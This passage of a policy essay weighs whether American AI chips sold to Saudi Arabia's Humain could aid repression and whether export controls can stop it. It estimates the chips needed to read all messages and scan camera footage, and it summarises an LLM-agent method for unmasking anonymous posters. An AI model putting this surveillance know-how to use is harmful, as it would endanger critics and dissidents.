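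The administration relies on trust as well as control. In Riyadh in May 2025, Sacks said that the spread of American technology was no risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*. Two months later he said he was confident that the Gulf states would honour their security agreement with the United States. He told The National (2025) that stories about smuggling gave people the impression that AI chips were "like diamonds in a briefcase", when they sit in machines more like mainframe computers. He is right that a rack of servers is hard to smuggle, but this addresses only the worry about chips reaching China, not the worry about repression.

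The conditions would protect Saudi critics only if they covered what the Saudi state does with the chips at home and Washington were willing to act when officials broke them. The main objection is that the known conditions were written to keep the chips away from China. Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish its requirements so that companies can invest with more certainty. He does not discuss human rights, but publication would also let outsiders see whether the requirements address surveillance.

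Humain is also preparing in case the United States cuts it off. In *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (2026), a Semafor interview published in September, Martin asked Amin about the United States' recent temporary block on access to some AI models. Amin answered that open-weight models, which their developers cannot switch off, gave Humain "an answer regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". Humain has agreements with the American developer Reflection AI and the French developer Mistral, and it has built a platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

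The episode shows that suppliers can cut customers off, and that doing so encourages customers to protect themselves. Humain has no comparable protection against losing its supply of chips, especially if it keeps its promise about Huawei. The argument is therefore stronger for hardware than for models. Even after a cutoff, though, the chips Humain already had would probably keep running for years.

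### Economic opening and social reform

Some supporters believe that foreign business will help make Saudi Arabia freer. This is the only one of the four arguments in which better treatment of Saudis is itself the aim, and the deals' main backers have said the least to support it. Egan told Goldman that the United States wants to bring the Gulf states "closer into the democratic orbit", but she did not explain how data centres would do that.

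The case is easiest to make through Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme for reducing the kingdom's dependence on oil. An economy based on technology needs educated workers, including women, and has to attract foreigners who could live elsewhere. Since the programme began in 2016, the government has let women drive and allowed cinemas to reopen. Amin's plans for Humain depend on skilled Saudis and foreigners. In Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN, on creating innovation sovereignty*, he describes bringing foreign chip designers to the kingdom to train Saudi engineers, and argues that talented people come to "build things that matter" as well as for the pay.

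Foreign investors could add some pressure. Amin told Martin that he wants third parties to provide 70% of Humain's financing and that the American investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. Investors of that size can ask questions that a Saudi journalist cannot, and Humain has a reason to avoid scandal because it plans to list its shares in New York. But the investors might not ask about political prisoners, since most worry about human rights only when abuses threaten their returns.

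Trump's position is quite different, though people sometimes confuse the two. Speaking in Riyadh in May 2025, he praised the kingdom's transformation and credited it to the region's own leaders rather than to Western interventionists "giving you lectures on how to live", according to the White House's *In Riyadh, President Trump Charts the Course for a Prosperous Future* (2025). Semafor's *Trump is awed by Riyadh’s transformation. So are Saudis* (2025) reports that the changes since his last visit in 2017 exceeded his expectations and that Riyadh's skyscrapers especially impressed him. This is an argument for leaving the kingdom alone, on the theory that its rulers will modernise it without outside pressure, and it gives some reason to leave human rights conditions out of a chip sale.

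Saudi officials describe the deals in economic terms too. When Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the AI partnership in November 2025, they emphasised innovation and long-term economic security, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). Saudi officials seem to have made no public commitment to stop the police or intelligence services from using the new machines. Amin has said the kingdom should offer its customers "robust data protection", but he has not spoken of protecting Saudis from their own government. His silence proves little, since no one asks him about it in the published interviews.

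Amin has been clearer about the values he wants Humain's models to have. He told Oxford Business Group that models trained without local data will not understand the region's language or values, and that a country without its own models becomes dependent on others. He said Humain could use data from "trusted governmental and private sources" to build models that are fluent in Arabic dialects and follow "regional norms and guardrails". The point about language is a good one, and rights groups such as SMEX partly agree. But in a country where insulting the crown prince can count as terrorism, a model that follows local norms might refuse to discuss him honestly.

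The reform argument assumes that economic opening eventually leads to more political freedom, or at least to less punishment for speech. The Saudi government, however, has loosened social rules and punished critics in the same years. Women gained the right to drive in 2018, the same year Saudi agents killed Khashoggi and police arrested Turki al-Jasser. A government that wants tourists and engineers has a reason to reopen cinemas, but not obviously to tolerate dissent.

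### Business customers and foreign tenants

The fourth argument is that most of the new machines will be used for other work. Saudi Arabia wants to sell computing power as it sells oil. Amin told Oxford Business Group that cheap energy, land and good connections could make the kingdom the world's third major centre for AI computing, after the United States and China, selling both at home and abroad. The US-Saudi partnership also aims to meet "local, regional and global demand". Soliman expects American cloud companies to use the Gulf as a base for serving Asia and Africa.

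There is some evidence of such demand. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Groq run what they call the world's largest AI inference centre, which has users in more than 130 countries, Semafor reported in 2025. In August 2026 Humain and AMD introduced "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for companies new to AI, aimed at industries such as oil and gas, finance and manufacturing, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Foreign governments are also lending support. Humain and Cohere announced their partnership during a visit to the kingdom by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, Arab News reported.

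Humain's financing also favours outside customers. Building a data centre costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, Amin told Martin, and lenders first want to know who has agreed to buy the capacity. For some large cloud companies, Humain puts up the building and the customer buys the chips. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers complete only about half of the announced capacity. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres cannot easily leave thousands of chips idle in case the security services want them.

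Amin's "data-embassy frameworks" could strengthen the case for foreign tenants. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where a foreign country's law governs the data even though the machines are in the host country. This might keep a Canadian or American company's data out of Saudi prosecutors' reach, but it would not protect Saudi citizens whose data a Saudi ministry holds.

Amin and the two governments make this argument as a sales pitch. To draw a conclusion about human rights from it, supporters of the deals have to assume that the risk of repression is lower when more of the computing goes to business. About 60% of the capacity that Humain announced in October 2026 is for an American customer, but the rest would still come to roughly 14,000 chips in Humain's own cloud. Opponents object that the share is the wrong measure, because the security services might need only a small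 part of a very large system. As the system grew, they could have more computing available even if their share of it fell.

The customers are also less certain than the announcements suggest. Amin has said at least twice that Humain sells its capacity before the machines are running, but this is a weaker sign of demand than it sounds because Humain has not built much capacity so far. Fortune notes that long-term customers could be hard to find after the drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. AWS had to move customers' work to other regions. If foreign tenants stay away, Humain will depend more on Saudi buyers, the largest of which is the state.

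Commercial contracts would not settle who is in charge either. When Martin asked about raising the target for data centres, Amin said he would "absolutely accelerate" if "His Royal Highness", presumably the crown prince, asked him to. He was talking about construction rather than surveillance, but it would be surprising if a company that builds at the crown prince's request refused a request from his security services.

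### Where the AI companies differ

American technology companies have mostly argued for access to the Gulf market without discussing Saudi Arabia's treatment of its critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle opposed the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, saying the limits stifled economic growth. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called security fears about the Gulf deals "naïve". xAI, which has the largest planned site of any foreign tenant, appears to have published no argument about human rights. The cloud companies also do not seem to have argued publicly that their presence would benefit Saudi citizens.

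Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been more openly uneasy about Gulf governments, though its position has shifted. In March 2024, bankers were looking for buyers for the 8% of Anthropic owned by FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors, and its executives cited national security, according to anonymous sources in a CNBC report summarised by The Block. As far as anyone has reported, even this refusal was not about human rights.

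In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". He was "not thrilled about it", but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Wired obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei accepted that taking the money was morally compromising but judged it justified, without claiming that it would make the Gulf states freer or keep China out, and in this he was franker than most of the industry has been about the region.

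Anthropic has since taken Gulf money. Abu Dhabi owns a small part of the company, as Biddle notes in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested again in a $65 billion funding round in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It is unclear whether Anthropic still refuses Saudi investment. The company already has an indirect connection to Saudi money, because it uses the Colossus 1 cluster that formerly belonged to xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI before SpaceX absorbed it.

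In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was already using the technology to censor speech and repress dissidents. Biddle accuses the company of a double standard because the paper does not mention Anthropic's investor in Abu Dhabi. The criticism is fair but limited, since an investor gets a share of the profits but not necessarily control over the models or the machines. A government that hosts a data centre has the machines on its own territory, where its police have authority. A company could therefore accept Gulf money and refuse to put its most powerful systems in the Gulf without contradicting itself, though Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether it would refuse to put them in Saudi Arabia.

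## What large AI data centres would add to state surveillance

Opponents of the chip sales assume that more computing power would help the Saudi state find and punish its critics, but how much it would help depends on the task. Hacking a phone takes almost no computing. Reading everything a population writes takes a large language model, but only a few hundred chips to run it. For most other tasks, the state is short of data or staff, which a data centre does not supply.

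### Phones and cameras

Spyware such as Pegasus attacks one phone at a time, and an ordinary server can receive the data it sends back, so Humain's clusters would have made no difference to the hacking of Ghanem Al-Masarir in 2018.

AI can help a state prepare phishing attacks. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents gathered public information about people and wrote them phishing emails. People clicked on these about as often as on emails written by human experts. Models are also getting better at attacking software, so a state might eventually build its own spyware instead of buying it. It would probably need a very capable model for that more than a large number of chips.

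Camera surveillance takes more computing than phone surveillance, but still not much. One program finds the people in each picture, and another turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with a database. According to NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, one B200 chip can run a mid-sized detection program on 1,079 images a second. AFP reported in *Saudis use AI, drones and thousands of cameras* (Iskandarani, 2025) that Mecca and its surroundings have more than 15,000 cameras. Finding the people in one frame a second from every camera would take about 14 of these chips. Matching the faces would take some more, but the main limits on this surveillance are the number of cameras, the quality of the pictures and the database of named faces.

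A large cluster would matter more if the police wanted to search video by description. Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in words, so an officer could search for anyone handing out leaflets without first training a program to recognise leaflets. These models also need far more computing. In a test that NVIDIA lists, 72 GB300s processed 1,305 images a second with one such model, about 18 per chip. At that speed, processing one image a second from each of Mecca's cameras would take about 830 chips. A network of 100,000 cameras would take about 5,500, or 16% of the number in Humain's licence. These figures are rough because the test used product pictures from online shops.

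### Reading a whole population's messages

Police can search text for keywords on ordinary computers, but such searches miss irony, dialect and deliberate misspellings. A large language model can often detect that a post mocks the crown prince even if it never names him, which until recently a state had to pay people to do.

A simple example shows how much computing this takes. Suppose the state had every text message that people in Saudi Arabia send. Freedom House gives the population as about 36.4 million. Assume that each person sends 50 messages a day and that each message has 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads:

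36.4 million × 50 × 100 = 182 billion tokens a day, or about 2.1 million a second

If one chip can read 10,000 tokens a second, 211 chips could keep up. That is 0.6% of the 35,000 GB300s in Humain's licence.

Fifty messages a day was the world average per WhatsApp user in 2024, when about 2 billion users sent about 100 billion messages a day (The Outlier, 2024). The estimate of 100 tokens per message is high. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, found that 75% of messages had 16 words or fewer. Arabic usually takes more tokens per word than Spanish, but most messages of that length would still be well under 100 tokens.

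vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a report from a project that makes free software for running language models, gives reading speeds measured on the chip that Humain may buy. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 read 22,476 tokens a second per chip. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 read only 7,360, because it does extra work to handle long documents. The table shows how the result changes with these speeds and with other assumptions.

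| Version of the example | Chips | Share of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed of 10,000 tokens a second | 211 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 at its measured speed | 94 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 at its measured speed | 287 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with 25 tokens per message | 72 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with 200 messages per person | 1,145 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reading every message ten times | 2,863 | 8.2% |

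Other tests support the same conclusion. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 tokens a second on the GB200, a slightly older chip. vLLM (2026) reached 25,000 with the Chinese model Qwen3.5, counting both input and output. Engineers tune such tests for speed, so a police system might well run at half the rate. Even then, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need less than 2% of the licensed chips.

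The model also has to write, which is slower than reading, but a 100-token daily summary of each person's messages would add only about three chips at the writing speed LMSYS measured. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the cost of owning and running a GB300 at $2.65 an hour. At that rate, 94 to 287 chips would cost between $2 million and $7 million a year, which would not deter a government.

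This result supports opponents' point that the security services would need only a tiny share of Humain's planned capacity. The 1.1 MW Nvidia cluster that Humain opened in September 2026 could probably do the work alone if it served nobody else. Supporters can reply that refusing to sell Saudi Arabia 35,000 chips would do little to stop it from getting a few hundred. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,688 tokens a second per chip on a Huawei machine with 384 chips. One such machine could read all the messages in the example and write the summaries.

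The number of chips needed is also falling as software improves. According to Nvidia, the speed of a GB300 in one standard test with DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second in six months. Watching a limited group of people takes even fewer chips. In *DeepSeek v4 Flash (Aiden Recipe from Reddit)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that two desktop machines running a smaller DeepSeek model processed about 1,574 tokens of input a second. That would cover the daily messages of about 27,000 people, probably more than the number of Saudi critics the authorities know by name.

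### Getting the messages, and someone to act on them

The example leaves out the hardest step, getting the messages. WhatsApp encrypts them so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, and a larger data centre would not break the encryption. The state can more easily get public posts, ordinary text messages carried by Saudi phone companies, and the contents of phones that police have seized or hacked. WhatsApp users also send about 7 billion voice notes a day, The Outlier reports. Software would have to transcribe those first, often from Arabic dialects it handles less well.

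The next limit would be the number of officers available to check flagged messages. In the example, the model reads 1.82 billion messages a day. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officers would have about 1.8 million false alarms to check every day. They could set the software to report only the worst cases, or use it only on people they already suspected. They could also act on the flags without checking them, which would be especially dangerous in a country where a single post can lead to years in prison.

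An American company could refuse to serve the Saudi police, but the police could still run an open-weight model, and these are easy to get. vLLM lists DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 among the leading open-weight models that run on its free software. Two GB300s have enough memory for DeepSeek-V3.2. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 800 gigabytes, so it needs at least three.

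### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Language models have also made it much cheaper to identify people who post under false names. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise what each user had written, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. It made no guess in most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

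The researchers also built a system for searching large groups. It extracts clues from a person's posts, finds the candidates with the most similar profiles, and uses a model to compare the most likely ones and rate its confidence. They estimated that with a million candidates, the system would find about 35% of people if nine in ten of its answers had to be correct. They extrapolated this figure from groups of up to 10,000 and warn that it is very uncertain.

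These results probably overstate the danger to a careful Saudi dissident. People who link their accounts have little reason to hide, and Hacker News users often write about their jobs. A satirist who never mentions work, family or home town gives a model less information to use. The agent seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists who had described their research in interviews that Anthropic published with some details removed. The researchers could not fully confirm the matches.

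Even so, the method could give Saudi officials some of the information they once paid a Twitter employee to find. Officials could now try to identify an anonymous satirist such as Abdulrahman al-Sadhan from public posts for a few dollars. Trying this on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000 and would not require a data centre in Saudi Arabia.

A large cluster would make a difference if the state wanted to investigate everyone. At the same price per person, running such an agent on all 36.4 million residents would cost between $36 million and $146 million. If all of that money went on GB300 chips at $2.65 an hour each, it would pay for about 1,600 to 6,300 of them for a year. This estimate is rough because the price the researchers paid presumably included the AI companies' profit. With a few hundred chips, the police could skim everyone's messages but would have to choose whom to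 investigate closely. They could investigate the whole population if they had several thousand chips and the necessary data.

### Joining databases and producing propaganda

The Saudi government can combine records on the country's 36 million people using ordinary servers. The usual obstacles are agencies that won't share data, names spelled in several ways, and privacy laws. Saudi law is a weak obstacle because, as SMEX points out, the data protection law makes an exception even for "the Kingdom's reputation". Language models can help match inconsistent records and let officials ask questions in plain Arabic, but these tasks take far less computing than reading everyone's messages.

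Propaganda takes little computing too. In vLLM's test, a GB300 running DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 2,800 tokens a second, enough for nearly five million short posts a day. A government also needs accounts that the platforms do not remove and readers who believe the posts. Saudi Arabia already has experience with online propaganda. SMEX describes large numbers of automated accounts that steered discussion of Khashoggi's murder on Twitter before modern language models existed.

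Propagandists can also use a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The accounts sometimes generated batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. The network did not need its own computing cluster for this, but its use of ChatGPT gave OpenAI a chance to detect it.

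### What Saudi Arabia already has

The Saudi government was using AI to analyse camera footage before Humain received its American licence. For the annual Hajj pilgrimage, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which manages government data and AI, runs two systems it developed with the Interior Ministry. Sawaher analyses video to count people and measure crowd density, and Baseer monitors crowds in and around the Grand Mosque in Mecca. According to Al Arabiya English's *How Saudi Arabia is using AI to transform the Hajj experience* (2026), the systems use computer vision and thermal imaging to find bottlenecks and predict surges.

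This work can save lives at an event where crowds and extreme heat have killed many pilgrims, but the same cameras and software can support policing. Arab News' *Saudi AI system enhances Hajj security, management* (June 2025) reported that Sawaher analysed pilgrims' behaviour and that the Hajj operation had more than 5,000 cameras. This is well below AFP's figure for Mecca and its surroundings, probably because the two reports count different things. According to DW, the authorities also planned to use facial recognition that year to keep out people without Hajj permits. Such a system could also identify a wanted dissident if the police added the person's photograph.

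SDAIA's spokesman said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Expands Use of AI to Serve Hajj Pilgrims* that Baseer also uses large language models, but he did not name them or explain what they do. Baseer shares its analysis with security agencies, so a Saudi system linked to the police already includes this kind of AI.

SDAIA also holds or handles a great deal of personal data. It provides the technology for a programme that checks pilgrims at 17 airports in ten countries before they fly. A portable device it developed with the Interior Ministry can record a person's biometrics, face and passport details within 40 seconds. Its Tawakkalna app shows Hajj and other official permits. These systems give the state verified names and faces, which are more useful for recognising people on camera than a larger computing cluster would be.

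The published descriptions of Baseer do not name the makers of its cameras or chips. Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Utilizes AI Systems to Enhance the Management of Hajj Operations*, on the 2024 pilgrimage, calls it a Saudi platform that runs on "national algorithms", which may be true of the software.

SDAIA has since moved closer to American suppliers. In November 2025 it signed agreements with seven US companies in Washington, according to Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* (2025):

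- Supermicro will work on servers and data centre design.
- Dell will help with infrastructure for AI and with training.
- Cisco will support digital services in the public sector and AI data centres.
- Boomi, whose software connects separate applications and databases, will work on AI data centres that use its technology.
- Accenture will help develop data and AI infrastructure and train leaders and staff.
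- SambaNova, which makes AI chips, will run events and training camps.
- GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, will explore training and joint projects.

The agreements with Supermicro, Dell, Cisco and Boomi are the most relevant to surveillance, because they concern equipment or software that SDAIA could use in its own systems. They also give SDAIA a way to get American technology without going through Humain. The announcement does not mention surveillance, so it does not show that the companies are supplying Baseer or Sawaher. It also gives no quantities and mentions no limits on use. SDAIA would still need an American licence to import the most advanced chips.

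Saudi agencies have had other sources of computing for years. SMEX counted seven cloud regions that foreign companies opened or announced in the kingdom between 2018 and April 2023. Oracle had three, and Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba had one each.

### Evidence from China and other states

The best evidence that AI surveillance strengthens authoritarian governments comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers looked at the effect of fine weather, which makes people more likely to protest. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

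The study's use of weather data helps separate the effect of the technology from the tendency of places with more unrest to buy it. But local governments that buy facial recognition may also hire more police, which could explain part of the difference. The contracts predate today's large clusters and language models, so any benefit to these governments did not depend on frontier AI compute. The study is only a rough guide to Saudi Arabia, where street protests are rare and the state mostly punishes people for what they write.

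There seems to be no comparable study of language models, but the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. Fergus Ryan, who researches the subject at the institute, warned in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that China is also exporting such tools. Ryan named Alibaba's Qwen as one of the models in the Chinese system. Anyone can download versions of Qwen, so another government could copy some of these methods without buying a Chinese product.

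OpenAI has published several cases of people asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance. One user, possibly in China, asked for promotional material and project plans for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably with ties to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". OpenAI banned both. The first user had not used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the tool.

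Similar cases followed in 2026. In February, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In June, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that had used its models to help design social media monitoring systems and to write propaganda. These cases show that some officials or contractors want such systems, but not how well the systems work. OpenAI also sees only what people do on its own service, so its reports would not include an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

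### Whether anyone has used the licensed chips for repression

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has used Humain's machines, or other American chips licensed for Saudi Arabia, to identify or punish a critic. Most of the known cases predate Humain. Saudi police arrested al-Sadhan and Turki al-Jasser in 2018 and Ahmed al-Doush in 2024. The media regulator questioned 49 people in May 2026, after Humain's first Nvidia shipment but before its Nvidia cluster opened. Humain already had Groq chips in service, but nobody has linked them to the case, and officials could have found the public LinkedIn posts in that case without AI.

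The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because the machines are new and outsiders have few ways of finding out how the state uses them. The security services do not publish which computers they use, and any reports Humain makes to BIS under its licence are not public. Outsiders would probably learn of misuse only from a leak, a foreign court case or a company that chose to disclose it.

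SDAIA would be a likely channel for misuse because it works with the Interior Ministry and already uses language models to watch crowds. It could rent capacity from Humain to make Hajj safer and later use it to search for critics, and the two uses would look much the same from outside the data centre.

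## Whether American control of the data centres can prevent misuse

Supporters of the deals count on American officials and companies to notice misuse and stop it. This requires someone who can see how a Saudi agency is using the machines and is both able and willing to cut it off. BIS has authority over nearly all the chips but knows the least about how they are used. An AI developer can see the most when it runs a model on its own servers, but a Saudi agency can avoid that monitoring by using an open-weight model.

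### What is known about Humain's licence conditions

The Commerce Department made its approval of chip exports to Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It said its Bureau of Industry and Security was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may still have been undecided in November 2025.

A month before the approval, Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require activity logs, audits and US inspections. People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, that the wider agreements with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had terms against diverting technology to hostile countries, but they would not describe the security conditions on the chips themselves. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin,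 told Bloomberg that the company had given American officials guarantees, but the one he named was the promise not to buy from Huawei. The State Department's summary of the US-Saudi partnership, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), lists chips, applications, infrastructure, skills and investment, but no limits on use.

No published or reported condition stops Humain from letting the Saudi police or intelligence services use the chips to find critics. The confidential licence could contain one, because BIS may consider human rights when it reviews a sale. But it probably doesn't, because the administration could easily have answered the rights groups by citing such a condition and has not done so.

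Logs and inspections could still help if the licence requires them. An inspector might find that the interior ministry had been using 200 chips around the clock and ask why. But BIS would have clear grounds to act only if the licence limited what the ministry could do with the chips.

Outside experts have mostly asked for conditions on subjects other than misuse. The Middle East Institute memo that calls for the requirements to be public recommends that they cover site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. Lawfare lists the misuse of advanced AI models among the risks of the Gulf deals, but its specific proposals concern Chinese technology and Gulf investment. The defence institute RUSI did warn that Gulf governments could use the technology for surveillance and repression.

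BIS has been more open about its terms for China, publishing a rule in January 2026 on sales there of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military, military-intelligence or weapons-related users, and describe how the buyer will stop such users from getting remote access. BIS could write the same kind of condition for Humain, naming the Saudi interior ministry and intelligence services instead of military users.

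American control could also loosen. Since July 2026, approved organisations in the Emirates have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence. These include government agencies such as the defence ministry and armed forces, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Rules against diversion and certain end uses still apply. The law firm expects this system to be the template for other Gulf states. A Saudi version on the same terms might let the interior ministry or the data authority SDAIA buy chips without going through Humain or an American operator.

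### What each control can see and stop

BIS officers can track chips by visiting a data centre and counting the machines, and software can do some of this remotely. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Either method could reveal that chips had left Riyadh for China, but not that chips in Riyadh were being used to read dissidents' posts. Locked rooms and vetted staff protect the chips and the models stored on them from theft, but they do not stop an authorised customer from using them to do harm.

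A data centre's operator knows much more, because it sets up each customer's account, sends the bills, and records how much computing and storage the customer uses. It can also close the account quickly. But cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' files, and customers often encrypt them. So an operator might notice that a police agency had started storing huge amounts of audio, but not know whose conversations had been recorded.

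Operators also screen customers before serving them. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on ownership or control by people in countries under US arms embargoes, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This screening would detect a Chinese company behind a Saudi front, but the Saudi police would pass it.

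Since 2009, BIS had held that export rules did not cover selling computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule makes an exception only for customers from embargoed countries, so Saudi security agencies remain free to rent Humain's chips unless the licence forbids it.

Extending the rule to Saudi agencies might not be enough, because it applies only above a total of 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to fewer than 380 GB300 chips. By the estimate given earlier, reading every text message in the kingdom would take between 94 and 287 of these chips. The threshold would have to be much lower to cover such a system.

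A developer can monitor use of its model most closely when it runs the model on its own servers, because every request passes through them. Automatic filters can flag a request to rank citizens by loyalty, and staff can then suspend the account. OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance tools. But much surveillance work looks innocent when each request is seen separately. A request to summarise 500 Arabic posts about unemployment could come from the labour ministry or the police.

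The developer sees less of how its model is used when another company hosts it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, developers have generally not been able to see customers' prompts, so the monitoring falls to Amazon. Humain also sells access to frontier models through its own marketplace, as Amin told Martin. A developer might then see only one customer, Humain, and not a ministry using the model through Humain.

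An open-weight model can run without its developer's involvement. Amin values these models as protection against an American cut-off, but the same independence frees Humain's customers from monitoring by a foreign company.

The last control is the threat to stop selling chips. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, reports that American restrictions in late 2023 halted or delayed major Gulf projects, so the threat gives the United States some leverage. Chinese companies responded by offering AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Without software updates, chips already in the kingdom would gradually become less secure and less able to run new models, but a surveillance system that already works would not need those updates.

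The threat is also out of proportion to the likely offence, because Washington would have to hold up a programme worth billions of dollars to American companies to punish the misuse of 200 chips. It might do that if the chips were helping the Chinese army, but the current administration seems very unlikely to do it to protect a Saudi satirist.

### The controls in four Saudi arrangements

How much these controls can do depends on who runs the machines and where the model is.

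| Control | Chips run by Humain | AWS zone in Riyadh | Cluster rented to a foreign company | American model supplied to a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Apply, but contents secret | Apply to imported chips; terms unknown | Apply to imported chips; may also bind the tenant | Apply only if the model runs on chips in the kingdom |
| Chip tracking | Location only | Location only | Location only | No help if the model runs abroad |
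| Operator's hold on accounts | Humain decides | AWS can suspend its own customers; unclear for Humain's | Usually the tenant decides | Depends on who hosts the model |
| Developer's monitoring | None for open-weight models | Possible for some hosted models | Possible if the tenant runs its own model | Good if the developer hosts it, poor if Humain does |
| Threat to cut off supply | Affects future chips | Affects future chips and cloud services | Affects future chips; the tenant can also leave | Immediate if the developer hosts the model |

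American control is weakest when Humain runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Nobody outside the Saudi state would see the requests or be able to close an account. The only American safeguards would be the licence and the threat to stop future sales, and BIS would depend heavily on what Humain chose to report. Humain's Nvidia cluster, which already serves a ministry, could work this way today.

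The AWS zone should be safer, though the division of work is not entirely clear. Chavez expects AWS to run the cloud software and Humain to build and run language models on it. The companies have published no security agreement, so oversight depends on export rules, Saudi governance and their own compliance staff. AWS could close the account of a ministry that bought directly from it, but if the ministry bought through Humain, AWS might not know which agency was using the service unless its contract required Humain to identify it.

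A foreign tenant has little reason to search for Saudi dissidents. In some of Humain's projects, large cloud companies also buy the chips themselves, which gives them more control. However, a tenant could rent capacity to someone else who would misuse it. Together AI's business is renting out computing, so much would depend on how it screened its customers. Outsiders cannot judge the screening for the 50 MW cluster described by The National, because Humain has not named the American customer. Saudi officials could also try to get a tenant's data through physical access to the building or through its staff. Encryption would make that harder, and some newer chips can keep data encrypted while they process it.

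American control could be tightest over a model supplied to a ministry, if the developer ran it abroad and dealt with the ministry directly. Under the plan for xAI's Grok, however, Humain would build the model into its own platform. xAI could still insist on knowing which ministry sent each request, but the companies have not said whether it will.

The larger problem is that Saudi agencies can choose between these arrangements. If xAI refused to help the police identify anonymous critics, the police could take the same job to Humain and run it on an open-weight model. The result might be worse, but it could still be useful. Strict rules at AWS and xAI would keep those companies out of the abuse, but would protect Saudi critics only if Humain's own clusters had comparable rules.

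### American law and the proposed data embassies

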